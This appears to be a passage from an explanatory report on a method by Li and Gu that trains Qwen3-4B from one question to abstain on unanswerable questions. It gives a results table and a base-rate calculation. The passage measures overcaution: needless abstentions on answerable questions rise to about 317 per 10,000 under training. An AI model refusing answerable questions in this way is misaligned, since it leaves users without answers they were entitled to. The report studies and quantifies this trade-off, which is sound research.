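Li and Gu used this one question to train the model to abstain. They instructed a frozen copy of the model to abstain if a question was unanswerable. They then made ten small updates to the original model, which did not receive the instruction, to bring its word probabilities closer to the copy's. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 744 new questions in mathematics, history and science.

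| Method | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Training on one question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training on the same question with the initial rate restored did not improve performance on unanswerable questions, so the effect depended on the missing information. Rep2Act addresses a similar problem with photographs by training a vision-language model to state, before it replies, whether it will answer.

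More than half of the test questions were unanswerable, which favours a cautious model. If the same rates held for 10,000 questions of which only 100 were unanswerable, the two-sentence instruction would lead to 28 more correct abstentions than no instruction, but also about 59 needless ones. Training on the payphone question would add another 11 correct abstentions but raise the number of needless ones to about 317. For this mix, the instruction would probably be the better choice.
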